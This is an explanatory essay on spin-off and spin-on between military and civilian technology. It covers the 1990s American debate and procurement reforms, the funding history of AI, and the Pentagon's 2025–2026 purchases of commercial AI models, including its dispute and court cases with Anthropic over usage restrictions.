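# Spin-off and spin-on: how technology moves between civilian and military use, and the case of AI

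## What spin-off and spin-on mean, and what Beyond Spinoff argued

Spin-off is the movement of technology from military to civilian use. In spin-on, armed forces adopt technology that companies developed for civilian markets. Airliners descended from military aircraft are a standard example of spin-off. The US Navy's reliance on more or less ordinary Hewlett-Packard computers in the mid-1990s is an example of spin-on.

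Both terms became common through an American debate around 1990. The Cold War was ending, defence budgets were shrinking and American manufacturers were losing ground to Japanese ones, so economists and engineers argued over whether four decades of military research had helped the country's industry or drawn resources away from it. The terms have returned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which commercial companies build and armed forces buy.

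Spin-off and spin-on are often confused with two related terms. A dual-use technology has both military and commercial applications, whichever came first. Civil-military integration is a government's goal of meeting defence and commercial needs from one shared base of firms, processes and technology. White, Bell and colleagues (1996) reviewed the literature for the Pentagon (the US defence department, which since 2025 also uses the name Department of War) in *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*, and found that people used "dual-use" to suit their purposes. The Pentagon's civilian leaders tended to mean spin-on. Government laboratories tended to mean spin-off, which gave them a reason to exist, whereas proving the merits of spin-on would have strengthened the case for abolishing them.

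### Four levels of flow, and a change of direction

"Spin-on" was in use before *Beyond Spinoff*, the book most people associate with the debate. Lewis Branscomb (1990) used it as an ordinary term in *Dual Use Technologies*, a lecture to the Engineering Academy of Japan. He knew the commercial side from his time as chief scientist of IBM, before he moved to Harvard.

He began with arithmetic that shows why the movement of technology between the sectors matters. In 1987 the United States spent $125 billion on research and development, about 40% of it, by his estimate, related to defence. If all the resulting knowledge passed freely through the economy, the United States had three times Japan's research effort behind its industry. If none passed between the sectors, the relevant measure was non-defence research as a share of national output, which was only two-thirds of Japan's level. Neither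 assumption is true, and the two measures are not on the same scale, since one is a total and the other a share, but a country that misjudges how well its technology diffuses will badly misjudge its own position.

Branscomb then sorted the flows into four levels by what moves. At the top are artefacts, finished objects designed for one sector and used by the other. He used "spin-off" and "spin-on" only for this level. Below it are tools and processes, which a factory can use to make something quite different for the other sector; he called this technology transfer. Next is co-development, in which the same team of engineers works for both sectors at once; he called this technology sharing. At the bottom is public scientific and engineering knowledge, which spreads fairly freely. He conceded that the labels were rough, and most later writers have used "spin-off" and "spin-on" more loosely,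 for technology at any of these levels.

The narrow usage is still useful because it separates the transfer of finished products from other links between the sectors. Branscomb ranked such transfers among the weakest links in the American system. Boeing had derived its 707 airliner from a military tanker and its 747 from a losing bid for a military transport, but its later attempts to do the same had failed. Branscomb thought that what military and civilian aerospace really shared was expensive design resources: computer models, aeronautical testing, and software for drafting and manufacture. Someone looking only for military products in civilian use would miss this kind of sharing. At Hughes, for example, one team of engineers built both commercial and military communications satellites, and the company's executives credited that arrangement with much of their success in both markets.

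The direction of flow can also reverse as a technology ages. A young technology typically offers some new function at high cost and in small numbers, and a government may be the only customer willing to pay. Spin-off happens in this phase. Later, volumes grow, firms compete on cost, and improvement comes in small steps. The civilian market then drives development, and the armed forces buy what others have developed. Microelectronics went through both phases. Military demand gave it an important early push, but by the time of the lecture the US government made up less than 10% of the market and military electronics drew mostly on civilian technology. New technologies often start with military customers, but they don't have to. Branscomb pointed out that Japanese consumer electronics firms were putting new technology into cheap mass products first and refining it for demanding customers afterwards.

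His best example of spin-off is the microwave oven, which was hard to make profitable. At the end of the Second World War, the Raytheon Corporation had 15,000 employees, all on military work that was about to stop. One of its engineers, whose job was to run in new magnetrons (the tubes that generate microwaves for radar), understood how they heated whatever absorbed their output and began to wonder how else that heat could be used. Raytheon sold a few expensive ovens to restaurants. It knew nothing about consumer marketing, so to reach households it merged with Amana, a refrigerator maker. The magnetron then cost $135, but the price of a household oven could cover only $30 for it, and at first the company absorbed the difference. The investment took about 15 years to make a profit. Several good years followed, until Japanese and Korean firms took much of the market.

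Spin-on had its own problems, as the MILVAX shows. When the Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new model of its VAX computer, Raytheon announced a version with the same architecture in hardware that met military specifications. It cost only about 30% more than the commercial machine, while a computer designed specifically for the military might cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent. The Pentagon officially encouraged such purchases, but neither the MILVAX nor a similar IBM product, the MIL-370, did very well. Branscomb blamed the armed services, which were slow to accept commercial equipment. Given the favourable price, the main obstacle must have been how the military bought computers.

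Branscomb's general rule for both cases is that technology moves from one sector to the other only if someone has the legal right to use it, enough experience to absorb it and an opportunity to apply it there. Often only two of these conditions hold. Raytheon had the right and the experience from the start with its microwave oven, but had to buy Amana to get the opportunity.

### The argument of *Beyond Spinoff*

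Branscomb developed these ideas in *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), which he wrote with John Alic, Harvey Brooks, Ashton Carter (later defence secretary) and Gerald Epstein. A review essay of the time in The American Prospect sets the book against a line of critics who saw military spending mostly as a drain on civilian industry. Seymour Melman had argued since the 1960s that it diverted capital and talent from civilian production. In *Dismantling the Cold War Economy* (1992), Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken argued that aerospace, communications and electronics had grown up behind a "wall of separation" from civilian markets, while steel, cars and machinery struggled without comparable support.

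Alic and his co-authors gave defence spending much more credit. In their account, the Pentagon bought so much that it dominated semiconductors, computers, jet aircraft and communications satellites in their formative years, and without it commercial applications would have come much more slowly. They also argued that this was deliberate. The United States professed to have no technology policy, but the Pentagon in effect ran one. Its officials understood that their weapons depended on broad technical advance, so they often paid for research with no immediate military use, and they bought early products in quantity until producers had learned to make them cheaply enough for commercial customers.

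This is compatible with the book's low opinion of spin-off. Promotional copy reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books describes spin-off as "a weak and expensive substitute" for direct support of commercial technology. Beyond Spinoff was attacking the belief that weapons programmes produce civilian benefits automatically and at no extra cost. It argued that very few technologies had passed effortlessly from a defence project to a commercial product, and that where the Pentagon had helped industry, it had done so by deliberate spending on a huge scale. If the aim was to help industry, it would be cheaper to do so directly.

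*Beyond Spinoff* also argued that the old arrangement no longer worked. An indirect technology policy had been good enough while American firms had a commanding lead. By 1992 foreign competitors were strong, and competition depended on constant small improvements to existing products. Military research on radically new systems did little to supply these. Bailey (1993), in *Dual Use Technology*, quotes the book as saying that the Pentagon, with its shrinking research budget, "can no longer support a state-of-the-art military by itself". It would have to draw on a commercial technology base that was larger, livelier and increasingly global.

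The separation of the civilian and military sectors stood in the way, and it harmed both. Beyond Spinoff blamed arcane contracting rules, contracts that reimbursed a firm's costs plus a fee, secrecy over technical data, and the practice of keeping some specialised producers almost entirely dependent on the military. Bailey, an Air Force colonel, saw the effect at first hand at Oshkosh Truck, a commercial manufacturer that had won large defence orders in the 1980s. The company was seriously considering splitting its single production line in two to keep government requirements away from its civilian trucks.

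The book's counter-example is the Lord Corporation, a maker of parts that damp vibration. Defence accounted for only 10 to 20% of its business, but military customers set it harder problems than commercial customers, and its engineers could try new ideas at the government's risk. Lord used the same people and plant for both markets, so it applied what it learned from military work directly to its commercial products. It avoided most of the paperwork because, as Branscomb had noted in his lecture, it sold to the large defence contractors and never to the Pentagon itself.

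*Beyond Spinoff* proposed reducing the separation between military and civilian industry and spreading technical knowledge widely among firms, with the Pentagon still a major sponsor of dual-use research. Markusen and Yudken wanted to take technology policy away from the military altogether. The historical evidence doesn't settle the matter, since nobody can observe whether semiconductors or jet airliners would have come later without the Pentagon. Branscomb himself had said in 1990 that it was impossible to assess the net effect of military technology on civilian competitiveness. The effect differed by industry and was clearly weak wherever civilian technology was ahead.

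Jay Stowsky, of the University of California, had been working on the same subject for some years. His April 1986 working paper, *Beating Our Plowshares into Double-Edged Swords*, was about how Pentagon policies affected the commercialisation of advanced technologies. Another, *From Spin-Off to Spin-On*, is about redefining the military's role in technology development. The university's online archive lists it under 2005, which is probably the year it was uploaded.

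### The reforms of the 1990s

Much of this diagnosis soon became policy. William Perry, President Clinton's defence secretary from 1994, argued that most of the technologies the Pentagon depended on, such as electronics and software, had commercial equivalents, so the country did not need a separate defence capability in them. His memorandum of 29 June 1994 restricted the use of more than 38,000 military specifications and standards, which set out what a product must be and how its maker must produce it. Officials could use one only where no adequate commercial specification existed, and even then they were to describe the performance they wanted and leave the method of production to the supplier.

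Congress changed the contract rules with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The act redefined commercial items and exempted companies selling them from having to give the government cost and pricing data. It also made it harder for officials to demand rights in a company's technical data, and it simplified purchases below $100,000. The old rules had kept commercial firms away because a small government order was not worth handing over their cost records and manufacturing know-how.

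*Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994), from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, set out the limits of the law. In 1992 the government made more than 12 million contract transactions in this field, and fewer than 3% of them accounted for over 90% of the money. Simpler rules for small and commercial purchases could therefore apply to nearly every transaction and still leave most of the spending under the old system, with its special accounting.

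The third measure, the Technology Reinvestment Project, funded spin-off, spin-on and the joint development of technology for both markets, instead of changing rules. The Clinton administration presented it as a way to meet military and commercial needs together. At first the administration stressed spin-off, as a way to help defence contractors who needed civilian customers and workers who stood to lose their jobs. That rationale became harder to defend politically when Republicans won Congress. White and colleagues record that Republicans regarded such uses of the defence budget as "pork", money for favoured districts at the expense of military priorities, and objected to the government picking commercial winners. Officials then moved the emphasis to spin-on, which let them claim that the project served the armed forces first. They did so more because the Democrats had lost their majority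 than because of any finding about which kind of flow worked better.

### How much integration could save

Reformers had promised large savings. Case studies estimated that the Pentagon's procurement rules added 20 to 60% to costs, and the military version of the STU-III secure telephone reportedly cost ten times as much as a commercial one. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that such figures would hold for defence spending as a whole. The commercial telephone, for instance, came out several months later than the military version and used cheaper, better components that had not been available before.

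To get an estimate for the whole defence base, the office first surveyed a sample of industries. It asked what share of the value of defence goods came from commercial purchases, from firms that ran defence and civilian work through common processes, and from segregated production. It also asked how far those shares might shift under reform. It then combined the answers with census data and a model of the flows between industries to see where the money went. It used more than 100 interviews, along with site visits and case studies, as a check.

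Savings on single items don't add up to savings on the same scale overall, because of how the money is distributed. About $180 billion went to private firms for national security in 1992, and the prime contractors, who deal directly with the government, accounted for some $99 billion of the value added. Combining civilian and military production is hardest at that level, because products such as submarines have no civilian counterpart. It is easiest among component makers several steps down the supply chain, but these firms received much less of the money, and many already served both markets, some without knowing that their parts ended up in weapons.

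The office estimated that reform could save from a few per cent of spending on the defence base to as much as 15 or 20%, depending on how far Congress was willing to go. The mildest package, close to what Congress and Perry were already doing, might save 3 to 5%. A more thorough reform might save 5 to 10%, on assumptions that many observers thought generous. The top of the range would require closing many of the government's own laboratories and depots, which Congress had resisted before. The study also uses a lower figure, 2 to 3%, to illustrate that even a saving that small would come to several billion dollars a year. The savings would not come quickly, because new weapons that incorporated commercial parts were some eight to ten years off.

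The office called its survey results suggestive, not definitive, and the underlying data were poor. The Pentagon had never tracked its commercial purchases, partly because nobody agreed on what counted as one. Its best recent estimate put them at 6.9% of goods and services, covering only the top two levels of suppliers.

In the end, the Office of Technology Assessment argued for integration more to secure access to commercial technology than to save money. Without commercial suppliers, the armed forces would fall behind in electronics, software and other fields where civilian firms led. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon had too few military receivers for the satellite navigation system GPS, so it bought several thousand commercial ones, which helped coalition forces find their way across the desert. Some of the commercial laptops it bought did less well because fine sand fouled them.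 But potential opponents could also buy commercial equipment. Branscomb had said in 1990 that the usual means of keeping military technology from them were becoming unworkable, and the office saw the same risk in the GPS receivers. If Iraqi forces had owned some, they would have had the kind of navigation data that proved decisive for the coalition.

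## Whether frontier AI is a spin-on technology

The case for calling frontier AI a spin-on technology is that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI raise the money to develop it, employ the researchers and sell the models to businesses and the public first. Armed forces then buy access to much the same products.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), before large language models were commercial products. He compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have so many uses that nobody needs a military reason to develop them. Private companies and universities were doing the leading research. Some robotics firms took military money, but DeepMind refused to work with military organisations. Identifying and tagging images was the same task for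 holiday photos as for the drone video the Pentagon wanted to analyse in Project Maven.

Horowitz was mainly interested in what this meant for the balance of power. If military AI stayed close to civilian AI, many armed forces would get it quickly, and the first country to adopt it would gain little lasting advantage. He saw two reasons this might not happen. The most important military uses might have no civilian counterpart and so come from defence research, which rivals find harder to copy. Computing might also become so expensive that only the richest companies and countries could afford the best systems. Frontier AI has since become very expensive, and the companies' spending is now a common argument for the spin-on view.

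### What the companies and the Pentagon spend

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments in a stock-market filing in November 2026. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI. The first figure is about fifteen times the second, but the two cover very different things.

The larger figure is the total of purchase and lease commitments. It excludes another $150 to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But $213.8 billion of it is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The payments run until 2045, and only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure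 Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026).

Those twelve months are the Pentagon's fiscal year 2027, so $69.8 billion is the fairer figure to compare with its budget. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion covers AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders, sensors and weapons. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that $46 billion of it is for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". The Pentagon requests another $54.6 billion for drones and autonomy under a separate heading, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Across both headings, the Pentagon is asking for more than Anthropic has to pay in the same year.

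The timing of the money supports the spin-on view better than the amounts do. The drone programme received only $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the $4.2 billion line for sovereign AI infrastructure had no funding in earlier years, as the military news site Defence Blog notes. Companies therefore built the frontier models of 2026 before the Pentagon had this money, and it may never get all of it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $350 billion of the $1,450 billion request under mandatory funding, outside the annual appropriations. The infrastructure line and nearly all the drone money depend on that mandatory funding. By July, leading Republican appropriators had voiced doubts about the bill meant to provide it, as Lackey (2026) reported in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. (Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the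 armed forces and wants Congress to fund such purchases.) The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the ordinary defence bill, which leaves about $281 billion that would need another source of funding.

Anthropic, by contrast, spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investor research site Sacra. That sum includes both serving customers and developing new models. The company's operating loss in the same period was $1.26 billion, so revenue covered most of its running costs. About 80% of that revenue comes from enterprise clients, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Civilian demand is paying for a large part of the technology, as the spin-on view predicts.

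### How well AI suits shared supply

A commercial lead is of limited use to armed forces if the product doesn't suit them. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1994 study listed the features that make it easier or harder for one industrial base to supply a product to both civilian and military buyers. The last column of the table applies these features to frontier AI.

| Easier to share | Harder to share | Frontier AI |
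|---|---|---|
| Meets similar needs in both sectors | Has no commercial relative, as with most weapons | Easier for office work, coding and analysis; harder for weapons |
| Buyers can readily adapt a commercial version | No entry | Easier: one model can take on many tasks |
| Production resembles commercial production | Needs special processes for performance or security | Easier for training; harder on classified networks |
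| Is a service | No entry | Easier: companies mostly sell access over a network |
| Comes from low in the supply chain, like a component | Comes from a prime contractor that assembles whole systems | Easier for the model; harder for the military system around it |
| Sells in viable volumes at a predictable rate | Sells in small or uneven orders | Easier: civilian customers provide the volume |
| Commercial technology leads | Defence technology leads | Easier |

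AI differs most from older commercial products in how it is adapted for military use. In the 1980s, military buyers of commercial computers had to put them in tougher hardware. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general-purpose models greatly reduce the cost of switching from civilian to military work. A model for medical diagnosis could help sort battlefield casualties, and one that answers customers' questions could help intelligence analysts. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, thinks this lower switching cost makes it harder for rival states to tell what a model is for.

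Converting a model to military use still has some costs. Hickey lists research for specific military uses, testing in military settings, connection to military hardware and compatibility with existing defence systems. Much of this work falls to whoever assembles the whole system, and the Office of Technology Assessment had found the system level the hardest to integrate with civilian industry. "Spin-on" therefore describes the model better than it describes a targeting or command system that contains it.

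### The state's part in making AI

Critics of the spin-on view point to the government's earlier role in developing commercial technology. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argued that governments paid for the riskiest early research behind products that companies later took credit for. Her best-known example is the iPhone, whose internet connection, satellite positioning, touchscreen and voice assistant all drew on publicly funded work. In *America Inc.?* (2014), the political scientist Linda Weiss gave security agencies the central role. She argued that American leadership in high technology came from a "national security state" that works so closely with private firms that it is hard to say where the public sector ends. If she is right, a military that buys commercial technology may be buying the result of work it helped to start.

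Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, is a good example of spin-off in AI. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme to build an assistant for office workers that could sort email, schedule meetings and learn its user's habits. The research institute SRI led one of the two teams. Some of its researchers co-founded Siri as a start-up, and Apple brought the assistant to its phones in 2011. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) calls Siri the prime example of what the agency's work in the field led to. DARPA supported the writing of this history, which is favourable to the agency.

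The broader history of AI funding also gives the critics plenty of support. AI began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field took its name, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped to start the field. But IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. DARPA (ARPA until the early 1970s) opened a computing office in 1962 and provided most of the American support for AI research until the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh suggests that AI depended on so few sponsors because researchers needed large, expensive computers and for decades produced little with clear commercial potential.

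DARPA's speech understanding programme shows how military money could lead to a civilian product. It began in 1971, with DARPA committing $3 million a year for five years. The head of the agency's computing office wanted a system with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers recommended 1,000. The system had to follow connected speech from many speakers on a limited subject and make errors of meaning less than 10% of the time. Alspector and Dietterich write that Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system beat the targets. The National Research Council is more cautious, because DARPA's managers disagreed about the tests and the agency cancelled the planned second phase.

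Harpy's approach came from an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, DRAGON, which used statistics to work out the most probable sequence of words behind a sequence of sounds. James Baker, who developed DRAGON, later founded Dragon Systems with Janet Baker. The company received a series of DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997, 26 years after the military programme began, it launched a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary for ordinary computers.

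Strategic Computing, which DARPA announced in 1983, was far larger. The agency committed $1 billion over a planned ten years to machine intelligence and faster computers. It chose three military applications to drive the research: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. But contractors had trouble meeting the milestones, and the market collapsed for the specialised AI computers that the programme had encouraged.

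The AI industry of the 1980s relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Frontier models are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Total spending on AI in the 1980s therefore overstates the Pentagon's contribution to today's models, and the neural network programmes are better evidence of that contribution.

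DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987. The next year it proposed spending $390 million over eight years on seven defence uses, all complex sonar, radar or infrared systems, according to Swarthmore College's *Military Funding*, a page that draws on an essay by Tyler Folsom. The agency may have spent much less than that, but it did fund research for eight years, starting with a two-year trial. In its tests on speech, sonar and target recognition, neural networks did clearly better than other methods. After a lull, DARPA began a programme in 2009 on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

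### The gaps in military funding

Defenders of the spin-on view can reply that the Pentagon was an unreliable sponsor of neural networks, the line of research that mattered most. In the late 1950s the Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the severe limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Federal funding for neural networks then largely ended, and other kinds of AI dominated research for about 15 years.

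Neural network research revived largely outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the centres that DARPA had favoured, as Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's missile defence plan. The first high-profile success came from Bell Laboratories, which used data from the US Postal Service to train networks to read handwritten digits. By 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines used the technology. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, when much larger datasets and fast graphics processors made it practical to train many layers. Technology companies then paid for the increase in scale that produced frontier AI.

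Early military funding doesn't make AI a clear case of spin-off either, because much of the research it paid for had no immediate military application. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of DARPA's computing office, defended AI as a key to better command and control, but he and his successors let researchers at the main centres follow their own interests for 10 to 15 years. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. In 1969, Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. The speech programme and Strategic Computing fit the definition of spin-off better than the AI research of the 1960s does.

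### Three papers

Three papers that led to today's models show how the funding changed. The first, *Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularised a way to train networks with several layers. The method measures the error in the network's output, works backwards to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Rumelhart and Williams were at the University of California, San Diego, and Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon. They thanked the US Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding. The foundation was private, but its money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which had started inside RAND, the Air Force's think tank.

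The second paper, from 2012, introduced AlexNet, a network that won an annual image recognition contest by a huge margin and persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Their paper doesn't name a funder, but Canadian public research money supported Hinton's group. A government therefore helped pay for this step, though it was a foreign one with a civilian purpose. Alspector and Dietterich write that DARPA's deep learning programme produced results after AlexNet, which suggests that the agency was right to back deep learning but hadn't funded the team that showed it worked.

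The third, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. All eight authors did the work at Google, one as a visiting student from Toronto, and the paper lists no outside funder.

Naval money helped pay for the first paper, a Canadian university produced the second, and a company produced the third. Three papers are a small sample, and acknowledgements leave out a lot, such as who paid for the authors' education or the development of the chips. But the papers fit the wider history, in which the American military's share of the work shrank as the technology became useful.

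### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute arises because Mazzucato and Weiss ask who made a technology possible, while Horowitz asks who leads it now. Both can be right if AI shifted from spin-off to spin-on as it matured, as Branscomb said microelectronics had. AI fits that pattern imperfectly, since it began with private money and later relied on civilian public money as well as the Pentagon's.

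They would still disagree about whether companies could have managed without the Pentagon. Speech recognition offers evidence for both answers. IBM worked on statistical methods in the 1970s because it hoped to sell more large computers, and by 1984 it had a system that could transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words. That suggests a company could have developed the technology by itself. But IBM had turned away from broader AI research around 1960, and Baker joined its speech group in 1975 straight from the DARPA programme. A stronger test would be to compare lines of research that lost their military funding with similar ones that kept it, and see which ones companies took up.

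Horowitz's argument would look weaker if the most valuable military systems needed models that no civilian customer wants, trained on secret data for purposes such as guiding weapons. If Congress pays for the sovereign AI arsenal, the way the Pentagon spends the money will help test the argument. If it spends mostly on commercial models and the computers to run them, AI will look even more like a spin-on technology. If it instead develops its own models and they outperform the commercial ones at military work, the lead in that part of AI will have moved back to the state.

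## How the Pentagon buys commercial AI, and who decides how it is used

Ashton Carter, who co-wrote *Beyond Spinoff*, became defence secretary in 2015 and tried to put its argument into practice. The reforms of the 1990s had made it simpler for the Pentagon to buy commercial products, but few young technology companies were selling to it. In April 2015 Carter announced an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), whose staff would look for useful companies and introduce them to military units that needed their products. It opened that August and made little progress at first. In May 2016 Carter replaced its leaders and had it report directly to him. The Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from the name in 2018.

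That year the Pentagon also set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI work across the armed services and train staff. DIUx dealt with companies, while the centre was meant to build expertise inside the Pentagon. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) records complaints that the AI bodies of this period had unclear or limited mandates and struggled to compete with companies for talent. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre with its data and digital-service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

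The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, ten years after DIUx opened. The website lets the department's whole workforce, military and civilian, use commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini, that are much the same kind of product companies sell to everyone else.

### How an other transaction agreement works

DIUx's main tool was the other transaction agreement, a contract exempt from most procurement rules. A company can keep its normal accounting, and the two sides negotiate who owns the resulting data and inventions. To qualify, a project normally needs either a significant contribution from a firm that hasn't recently worked under the Pentagon's full cost accounting standards or company funding for at least a third of its cost.

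A Pentagon office typically publishes a short description of a problem, and companies respond with brief outlines of what they could supply. The office invites the most promising companies to pitch, then negotiates a prototype agreement with the winner. The prototype may be an existing commercial product that a military unit tries out. If the agreement was awarded competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without another competition.

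The step from prototype to production can go wrong. In 2018 the Army awarded a production deal worth up to $950 million to REAN Cloud, which had been moving military software to commercial servers under a DIUx prototype agreement. The Pentagon soon cut the deal to $65 million, and Oracle, a competitor, challenged the reduced deal. Congress's auditors upheld the challenge because the prototype agreement did not provide for production and REAN hadn't finished all the prototype work.

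The Defense Innovation Unit reports that about half of its completed prototypes have led to production contracts. In that figure, a small first order counts as much as adoption by a whole military service. The Pentagon hasn't kept consistent figures for other transaction agreements as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether the unit's rate is typical.

### The labs' turn towards defence

In 2018 the main obstacle to the Pentagon buying AI from Google was the company's own staff. Google had been helping to analyse drone video for Project Maven, and several thousand employees signed a protest letter. On 1 June managers told them that Google would not renew the contract. A week later the company published principles that ruled out work on surveillance that violated international norms and work on weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

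The labs began relaxing their rules in 2024. On 10 January OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. In June Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors on 4 November. Three days later Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025.

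On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype other transaction agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and committed about $2 million at signing. On 14 July it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to the same amount. By then none of these companies objected to military work in general. The remaining disagreement was about particular uses and who had the final say over them.

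### The dispute with Anthropic

The fullest public account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The contract allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

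In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second, which concerns what the law ought to forbid. On surveillance, the Pentagon therefore had a stronger case that a supplier was taking on a decision that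 belonged to the government.

When Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. This inconsistency later counted against the government in the California case.

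Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Talks continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

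### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to separate cases.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
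| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under section 3252. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his own authority and some claims against individual agencies. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's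 government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

In Washington, by contrast, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

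Their ruling depended on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers people who might "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that those words describe hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" as simply to arrange or control skilfully, so it considered Anthropic's conduct regardless of motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out this reasoning and the dissent. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

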